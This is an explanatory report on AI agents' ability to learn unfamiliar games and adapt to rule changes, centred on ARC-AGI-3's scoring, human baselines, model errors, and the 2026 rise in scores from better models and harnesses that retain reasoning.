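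Before each batch of cases, the agent can make up test cases and see how good each response would have been. Its accuracy is scaled so that random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 53. The other five models scored below 40, including GPT-6 Luna with 35. No people did the tasks, so there is no human score to compare these with.

Six of the models had learned enough for the change to lower their scores. The average drop was 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. By the last two batches, their scores were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. This sudden drop and partial recovery resembles the pattern in a NovPhy trial.

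Scores fell by 2 points when the researchers required a minimum number of test cases before every batch, even though the average number of test cases rose from 34 to 54 per episode. The standard version deletes completed cases and the agent's choices from its context, and keeps only the resulting scores and the agent's own test cases. Leaving the completed cases in context raised scores by 9.4 points on average. Part of the models' difficulty therefore comes from a restriction that many real agents wouldn't face. But the two results together also suggest that the models could learn from useful evidence and were worse at choosing which cases to test.

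The models also tended to stop at a partial answer. In 36.3% of eligible episodes, the agent gave identical descriptions of the rule before and after it changed. Agents noticed more often when one factor replaced another than when a familiar factor's effect reversed. Rechecking old test cases may have helped, since five of the eight models recognised changes better in episodes where they rechecked more. GPT-6 Luna rechecked fewer than one case per episode on average and gave an unchanged description in 65.6% of its eligible episodes. Some of these failures may have begun before the change, because an agent that never identified a factor can't notice that its effect has reversed.

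*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) also reports that some agents commit to a hypothesis too early. Only AI agents played the game, in which they search a grid for three key fragments and then leave through a door, seeing only the nearby cells. Conditions such as the reliability of movement can change every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent to another place every 50. On the smallest grids, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 50% of games, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in 48%, GPT-5 mini in 34% and Qwen3-235B in 2%. On the largest, the first four succeeded in between 26% and 38% of games, and Qwen3 failed every time.

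This study is weaker evidence about unannounced changes. Agents read in their instructions that the world might change, and the event log could display a notice when it did. On the smallest grids, GPT-5 mini's successful games lasted only 23 steps on average, so many of them probably ended before the first change. The researchers tracked how often agents scanned their surroundings, but those counts don't measure what an agent believed. AdaExploreBench is better evidence of early commitment because agents had to state the rule both before and after the change.

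## How far behind people was AI in unfamiliar games in early 2026?

In March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without instructions. A score of 100% means finishing every level about as efficiently as a capable human beginner. AI was far behind people, but the scores make the gap look larger than it was. A model could finish a sixth of the levels and still score under 1%, and people finished the public games in only about 42% of their attempts.

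### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, introduced ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, 2026). The benchmark applies Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Anyone can play 25 of its 135 games, while ARC Prize keeps 55 private for testing companies' models and another 55 for a competition. According to the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the private games are harder for both people and AI and share few mechanics with the public ones.

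The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action per turn, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones.

The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so players have to rely on basic ideas about objects, space, physics and purposeful behaviour. People therefore lose some cues that help them in ordinary video games, as they did when Dubey and colleagues redrew keys and ladders as plain blocks.

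Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, and Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe an early version of one public game, ls20. A player has to work out roughly the following:

1. The arrow keys move an object around a map. A bar on the screen shrinks with each step, and the level restarts when the bar runs out.
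2. Moving onto a certain object changes the shape of a symbol, which acts as the player's key.
3. The level ends when the player reaches the exit with a symbol that matches it.
4. In level 2, some objects refill the bar, so a detour can be worthwhile.
5. From level 3, the symbol's colour has to match too.
6. In the last level, the player can see only part of the map.

Sawtell-Rickson tried writing programs to solve ls20 and another game, and about 80% of the code dealt with interpreting the picture. He had understood at a glance that a shrinking row of purple squares showed the steps remaining, but he had to code this explicitly into the program.

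ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests how well a player learns an unfamiliar world, rather than how well it gives up a familiar rule. What a player learns in the first level of ls20 remains useful in the last. A new level can show that a guess was wrong, but it doesn't change a rule that used to work, whereas NovPhy did this by inverting gravity.

### What the preview taught about brute force

ARC Prize tested the format in summer 2025 with three public games and a 30-day competition on three hidden ones. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the winner, StochasticGoose, completed 18 levels but used 255,964 actions. StochasticGoose was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and tried those more often. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks before it learned where clicking had an effect. People need fewer than five actions to finish that game's first level.

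Rudakov and colleagues' program made progress without any learning. It keeps a map of every screen it has seen and the actions it has tried on each, then goes to the nearest screen with an untried action. This works because the same action in the same situation always has the same result in these games. In full-length runs, the program completed a median of 30 of the six games' 52 levels. It struggled when there were too many possible screens to search, as in ls20 from the third level on. Random play limited to 4,000 actions per game completed six levels of the hidden games, one more than the best language-model entry.

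Counting completed levels therefore rewards persistence as well as understanding. When scored on efficiency, that language-model entry got 8.04%, completing five levels and using 11,890 actions, while a search program got 6.71%, completing 13 levels and using 109,108 actions.

For the full benchmark, ARC Prize tested each new game with up to a million steps of random play to check that random moves could not beat any level after the first. ARC Prize was more lenient with first levels. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries.

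### How the score works

For each level an AI completes, ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of actions, $h$, by the AI's number, $a$, and squares the result:

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that matches the baseline earns 100% for the level. Taking twice as many actions earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Only actions in the game count, so reasoning between moves doesn't affect the score. The technical paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but ARC Prize's scoring guide gives a maximum of 115%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%.

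Later levels count for more. If a game has $n$ levels and the AI completes the first $k$, its score for the game is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}l}\right)$$

The overall score is the average over all games. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the first level is worth 1/21 (4.8%) of the game's score and the last 6/21 (29%). The first term in the formula prevents very efficient play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones.

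At launch, the baseline was the second-best human result on each level, and no level could earn more than 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median result among players who completed the level and raised the cap to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest route, so a lucky player could set a standard that others could not meet. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100% overall.

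The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. One reason may be that few people finished the hardest levels. When only two or three people complete a level, the median under ARC Prize's method is still the second-best result. This applied to the final level in five of the 25 public games.

### What a score under 1% means

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the launch scores as 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Grok 4.20. Newer models overtook them within months, and one has since surpassed the human baseline, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

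These scores do not show what share of the levels the models finished. Suppose all 55 games used for testing had six levels. GPT-5.4 could have scored 0.26% by finishing only the first two levels of one game (0.6% of all levels) at the human baseline. It could also have gotten the same score by finishing only the first level of every game (17% of all levels) with about 4.3 times the baseline number of actions.

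Results from individual public games show the same effect. Opus 4.7, a later model, finished one of the seven levels of ka59 and scored 2.04% for the game. In ar25 it finished one of eight levels and scored 0.15%, which implies it took more than four times the baseline number of actions.

A model's score limits how many games it could have finished. The 20 April version of the technical paper, which describes the revised scoring, lists a top score of 0.50%, for Opus 4.6. Over 55 games, that adds up to 27.5% of the full score for one game. A finished game earns at least 4%, so Opus finished at most six games, or 11%. At least two of roughly ten people finished each of the 55 games, so AI was behind people even without the penalty for extra actions.

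Comparisons between the models are much less reliable. The paper's table also gives GPT-5.4 a score of 0.20%, lower than at launch, although the April change could only have raised it. New runs or revised games probably explain the drop. Two levels of one game can be worth 0.26 percentage points, so differences this small are weak evidence of which model is better.

### What "humans score 100%" means

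ARC Prize announced the benchmark with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human score describes the panel as a whole, not a typical person. ARC Prize paid 458 members of the public in San Francisco to take part, and they had one attempt at each game they played. (The technical paper counts 486 people and 414 candidate games, many of which were not in the final benchmark.) At least two people finished each game that ARC Prize kept.

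ARC Prize guaranteed this result by revising or dropping games that fewer than two people finished. The rule is not very strict. A game that only one person in five could finish would still pass about 62% of the time if ten people tested it.

The published results for the public games show how much success varied:

| Game | Attempts | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
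| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| ft09 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 342 | 145 | 42% |

We calculated the totals in the bottom row from ARC Prize's table, which lists each game separately. The unusually large number of attempts at lp85 has little effect on the share, which rises to 45% if each game is weighted equally.

Some people who failed could have finished. Sessions lasted 90 minutes and people earned an extra five dollars for each game they finished, so giving up on a hard game could make sense. Half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes. But ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through games with little effort, and designed the public games to be easier than the private ones. The share for the whole benchmark could therefore be lower than 42%.

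The table shows how far every player got in five of the public games. On the scale used for AI, their average score would have been at most 67% even if they had all played with perfect efficiency, because many did not reach the last level. In *momom2's shortform*, a critic of the benchmark roughly estimates from the technical paper's graphs that average human performance is between 40% and 80%. Even 40% is about 100 times Gemini's launch score.

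momom2 also objects that the baseline includes only people who completed the level. This matters most in late levels, which only the stronger players reach. An AI that finishes such a level is being compared with the best of the panel, and squaring the ratio makes any shortfall look larger. ARC Prize defends the squaring as a way to separate near-human play from much less efficient play, since without it an AI that took twice as many actions as people would still earn 50%.

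### Three errors that kept models from progressing

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the private test games of ARC-AGI-3, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common errors in 160 of the models' runs. ARC Prize used AI tools to compare the models' reasoning on the public games with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used separate runs in which it prompted the model to explain its choices.

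The most common mistake was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, the player has to turn a container the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth step and the key that applied the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two. In cn04, it correctly worked out that it could rotate a shape and then place it, but it then tried to make whole shapes overlap and wrongly treated changes in the top row as progress.

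The models also mistook some games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and cd82 as a simulation of falling sand. It then wasted actions on moves that would have worked only in those other games.

People make such comparisons too. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games. In 26% of 144 successful runs, a player compared something to knowledge from outside the game. One player in bp35 took an object for a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, tried to use it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. AI agents that later finished public games made comparisons in 22% of their successful runs, so making them doesn't prevent success. Success depends on whether the player abandons a comparison that fails. However,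 Liu and colleagues included only successful runs, so their data do not show how often people who failed had kept using a bad comparison.

The third error was to finish a level without learning the game. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions even though it misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus treated each target as something to fill by clicking on it, and never recovered. Its success on the first level had hidden the mistake, much as perfect scores in ordinary Pong hid some agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle.

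Opus could start a game correctly and still go wrong later. In ar25, which involves mirrored movement, it identified the mirroring by its fourth step and finished the first level. In the second level, it discovered only after 227 steps that the line of reflection could move, and it then made up rules about punching holes.

ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. In ar25, GPT-5.5 also identified the mirroring, but instead of acting on that, it went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Advice to commit to a theory sooner might therefore help GPT-5.5 but harm Opus.

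A player can finish a game without fully understanding it. In half of the successful human runs, Liu and colleagues found descriptions that left out details. For example, one player noted that an enemy followed the player's path but didn't mention its delay. They also identified 15 false conclusions that people had accepted, and saw evidence that people later corrected 11, so some people may have finished a game while still believing something false about it. ARC Prize did not analyse unsuccessful human attempts in the same way, so it is unclear whether the three errors it described are more typical of AI than of people who get stuck.

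### Seeing and remembering the games

Some of the models' trouble may have come from how the games were presented to them and how much information they could keep between turns. In the official test, a model received a short prompt telling it to win, and only what it wrote in its reply carried over to the next turn. ARC Prize allowed no specialised harness, the software built around a model, because it wanted to measure the model's own ability rather than the ingenuity of the harness's developers.

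ARC Prize argues that the models could perceive the games well enough. In a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University, though in the game bp35 it scored 0% either way. But the harness let the model use Python code to search and transform its record of the game. The tr87 result therefore shows that the format contained enough information to win, but not how well the model could read the grids without code.

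*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the visual format by converting five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, in about as many steps as people. The model had scored 0.37% at launch, but these five games came from the easier public set. The standard DiG-bench set-up also keeps the game's history and the model's reasoning between turns, so better memory may have helped as much as the switch to text.

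Gemini still had difficulty finding the rules when games had no pictures. DiG-bench has 70 text games of its own, and at least one person finished each of them on the first attempt. Gemini won 18 when it had to discover the rules and 69 when Battleday and colleagues told it the rules.

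## What closed the gap on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026?

Between July and November 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3's private test games rose from 7.8% to 100%. Stronger models account for most of the rise. Much of the rest came from software that let models keep their earlier reasoning, which the official harness had discarded after every move. Practice on similar games may also have helped, but how much is unknown.

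### Scores, games and harnesses

The scores that circulated during 2026 are easy to misread because they came from different sets of games and different harnesses, so the table separates them. "Standard" is ARC Prize's own minimal harness. The dates of ARC Prize's own tests and its highest score for each model come from its *Results*. The Standard scores from October onwards and the competition result come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

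| Date | Model or team | Games | Standard harness | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Private | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Private | 30.2% | – |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% (OpenAI's settings) |
| 21 August | Claude Opus 5 | Public | – | 100% (NVIDIA's agent system) |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Private | 62.7% | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |
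| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Private | 49.8% | 97.5% (Provider Adapter) |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Private | 81.2% | 97.7% (Provider Adapter) |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Private | 70.3% | 100% (Provider Adapter) |
| 4 December | Tufa Labs | Competition | – | 72.6% (its own software) |

The *Results* list doesn't show which harness produced each score, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has only two, the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the Standard harness, so its 97.7% must come from the Provider Adapter. Opus 5 scored 30.2% before ARC Prize introduced the adapter.

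Two widely reported comparisons mixed these conditions. The Decoder wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the easier public games. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

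The gap closed only for the strongest models. On ARC Prize's list, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. Thinking Machines' November model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 2.6%, although it scored 82% on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles. A model that can work out a rule from examples evidently can't always find one by exploring.

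### What each harness keeps

OpenAI looked into the Standard harness because Sol's low score made no sense to it. The same model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened on each turn:

1. The model received the current screen as text, together with a record of its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them.
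2. It reasoned privately about what to do.
3. It replied with an action and any notes it wanted to keep.
4. The harness discarded the private reasoning, so on the next turn the model had to work out the game again from the record and its notes.
5. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

If each cell of the 64-by-64 grid takes one character, the record can hold about 42 screens. After 100 actions, a model would no longer have access to the results of about the first 58.

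The Provider Adapter changes the last two steps. It keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, it condenses the older material instead of deleting it, a process OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI uses both features in its own products, and neither contains information about the games.

In July, OpenAI tested the same two features on the public games. Sol scored 38.3% with them, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time on each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and it followed more coherent strategies.

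OpenAI adds that it trains its models with their reasoning retained. The models learn to rely on their earlier thoughts, which are missing under the Standard harness. The harness therefore takes them outside their training distribution for a reason unrelated to the games.

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

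| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The setting changed the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Leaving one of the 55 games unsolved lowers the score by up to 1.8 points, so the small differences in the right-hand column could easily be due to chance.

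In the bottom row, the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points with the effort set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. This is odd if preserving that reasoning is the adapter's main benefit. The gain at that setting probably came from keeping a better record of a long game, but this is uncertain because neither company has published separate scores for the two features.

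Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At the low setting, some of that thinking would move into the private reasoning, which the harness deletes.

Better memory also made the test cheaper to run. Astra's best run with the adapter cost $18,817, versus $26,098 for its best Standard run. The adapter run still cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

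### How Astra wrote down the rules

Memory helps only if a player has something useful to remember. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of symbols and rules, in a shorthand it made up as it played. In the game s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms that extend, retract and rotate, its notes contained entries like these:

- "Lengths: 14=1" recorded the current length of the mechanism with colour number 14.
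- "rotate=(49,18)" recorded where to click to rotate something.
- "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan, listing changes to two mechanisms in the order Astra meant to make them.

In another game, wa30, a note recorded the turn number, where the character was, which way it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

Together, such notes make up a small world model that lists the objects, their current state and the control that changes each one, so the AI can work out the effect of a plan before acting on it. EMPA, the agent that learned simple video games from explicit theories, did something similar, but its designers gave it the language for its theories in advance.

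This approach addresses the most common error ARC Prize had found in earlier models. For example, Opus 4.7 identified two controls in cd82 but never combined them. Notes that list the controls, the state and the plan together make such combinations easier to find. GPT-5.5's tendency to drift from one theory to another may have had a different cause. A model that loses the reasoning behind a theory after every move has less basis for keeping that theory.

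Poor memory can't explain all the earlier errors, though. In ka59, Opus kept a mistaken theory from the first level, and a perfect record of the game would have helped only if Opus had rechecked that theory.

The shorthand is especially valuable in the Standard harness, where notes are the only part of the model's thinking kept between turns. Dense, precise notes preserve more of the model's understanding, which may be one reason Astra scored so much higher than Sol there. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise. ARC Prize didn't test whether the notes caused Astra's better play or only reflected its understanding of the games. Limiting the length of the notes, or requiring ordinary sentences, would help answer that.

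Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He welcomed the result in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but says the key question is how robust Astra's ability is, and that nobody yet knows the answer.

When Astra could also write and run code, its models became more elaborate. ARC Prize tested it in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it built a separate set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra began with a program for finding its way around. It then added one for combat, another for guards that move, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. People had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

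### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The baseline leaves out people who failed the level, so Astra was more efficient than the typical successful player.

ARC Prize found a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which the best models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. It had expected models to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games, because they would need more exploration. The pattern suggests that Astra lost points in the Standard harness mostly on levels it couldn't solve, rather than on levels it solved slowly.

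Because each level's score is capped, the scores don't show how far ahead of people the models are. An AI that needs half as many actions as the baseline earns 115% for the level instead of 400%. A score near 100% therefore means only that the model roughly matched or beat the baseline on almost every level.

OpenAI estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, Sol scored somewhat below the average tester in July, even with its memory restored. Astra's scores with the adapter in September were about twice the human average, even though it was playing the harder private games.

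### The software or the model?

In the headline, Constantin credits the harness with Astra's 99.9%. The strongest support for this view comes from three results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same public games, with the same model parameters each time. It scored 13.3% with the Standard harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that it scored 95.4% with a harness called Schema.

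Schema makes a model do deliberately what Astra did in its notes. The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against the record of play, and uses the program to plan. With two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema reached 99%. The scores are somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran games that went badly with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score.

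NVIDIA (2026) reported an even larger effect for Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), an agent system it built to speed up programs for its graphics chips. AVO's main agent writes and runs code and has a lasting memory. A supervisor monitors its progress and can step in when it gets stuck. With Opus 5 as its model, AVO completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%.

NVIDIA presents this as a rise from a 30% baseline, but that is the score ARC Prize lists for Opus 5 on the private games, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score was 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the private ones. Opus 5's baseline on the public games was therefore probably above 30%, which would make AVO's contribution smaller than it appears.

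The competition also supports the software explanation, since entrants had to use models that could run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a leading entry built on an open Qwen model and run on a single graphics card. The agent tests its ideas with short sequences of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs, which it can still use when its context fills up. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

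Competitors credited training and better models as well as software. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training. Tufa Labs, the eventual winner, had also led at the halfway point in June with an agent that played by writing Python. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its progress to better base models and the ability to see the games as images. Specially made tools had hurt performance, and the model did better when it improvised.

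OpenAI reads the same evidence differently. It argues that the Standard harness made its models look worse than they were, and that the two settings only restored the conditions in which people use them. The comparison with people supports this. The human testers kept their ordinary memory throughout, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move, with only a list of moves and a few notes to go on, would also struggle with a long puzzle. The adapter therefore makes the comparison fairer with respect to memory. The same argument doesn't cover AVO or Schema, because the testers could not write programs to search for a solution.

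Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he considers general-purpose settings acceptable if they are available to all users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but thought this was fine as long as the settings and costs were clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

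Standard scores rose from 0.5% for the best model in April to 81.2% for Fable 5.2 by November. Neither more memory nor a fairer test explains the rise. Sol scored 7.8% in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September, both with maximum reasoning and without the adapter.

By a rough calculation, the newer model accounts for well over half of the rise in score between Sol and Astra, whether the model or the harness is changed first. At maximum reasoning, the score rose about 91 points, from 7.8% for Sol with the Standard harness to 98.6% for Astra with the adapter. Changing the model first adds 55 points, and changing the harness then adds 36. The opposite order requires Sol's score on the private games with its memory restored, which OpenAI has not published. That score is unlikely to be above the 38% that Sol got on the easier public games, so changing the model second would probably add at least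 60 points. However, points on this scale are only a crude measure of ability.

The adapter also helps some models more than others, adding 17 points for Fable 5.2, 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. So Fable leads GPT-6.2 by 11 points with the Standard harness but trails it by 2 with the adapter. Because each company's adapter uses that company's own features, small differences between adapter scores are poor evidence of which model learns best.

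### Had the models practised on similar games?

A company could train its models for ARC-AGI-3 on thousands of new games made in the same style as the 25 public ones. The models wouldn't know the solutions to the private test games, which share few mechanics with the public ones and are hidden so that, according to ARC Prize, competitors' agents can't succeed by memorising them. But the models might still learn useful habits from the practice games, such as trying every key once or checking whether a shrinking bar limits their moves.

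It is unclear whether Astra had such practice. Neither OpenAI's July article nor ARC Prize's analysis discusses it. Marcus complains more generally that too little is known about how Astra works, which makes it harder to predict what it can't do.

An experiment on the public games suggests how much prior knowledge can help. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent that used GPT-5.6 to win all 183 levels and wrote manuals for the games. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model from Google, scored 96.4% after learning from those manuals. The games were already familiar to it, so its score reflects how well it could use instructions.

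Developers can study the public games in a similar way while they build a harness, so the near-perfect public scores of July and August are weaker evidence of learning in unfamiliar worlds than the private scores that followed. One prizewinner at the competition's halfway point also warned that results on the public games poorly predicted leaderboard results.

The private games used for testing companies' models aren't completely secret either. ARC Prize calls them "semi-private", presumably because testing a model requires sending each screen to the company's servers. The public therefore has to trust the companies not to train on these games, though this doesn't show that any company has.

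The competition provides cleaner evidence because its agents run without internet access on games that the entrants have never seen, so nothing about the games can reach the developers. Tufa Labs' 72.6% is strong evidence that an agent can learn games of this type that it has never seen, though it may have practiced on similar ones. Frieder trained no parameters on the test games, but one of the selected entries switched to parameters from reinforcement learning after six of its nine hours. No one has claimed the $700,000 prize that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves for the first eligible agent to score 100%.

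Results outside ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the improvement isn't limited to its format. Astra also did much better than the average student in Learn2Play Bench's text games, which have no grid of coloured cells. A stricter test would hold the difficulty constant while making the games less and less like any format available for training. If scores stayed high, practice on similar games would be a poor explanation for them.

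### Is a perfect score general intelligence?

The results revived the argument over AGI. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Astra as AGI, but Marcus disputes this. He expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where answers are easy to check.

ARC Prize's view lies between the two. On OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calls Astra a "meaningful step change" in solving novel environments and learning to do so efficiently. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It notes that the games have a narrow format, fixed goals and rules that always work the same way.

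High scores also call for caution because Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for both prior knowledge and experience, while action efficiency measures only experience. Two players who finish a game in 50 actions get the same score, even if one has practised on a million similar games and the other on none. A score of 100% therefore shows that a model needs very little experience to learn these games, but not how much preparation made that possible.

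According to Faisal, ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to invent new ideas as well as apply existing ones.
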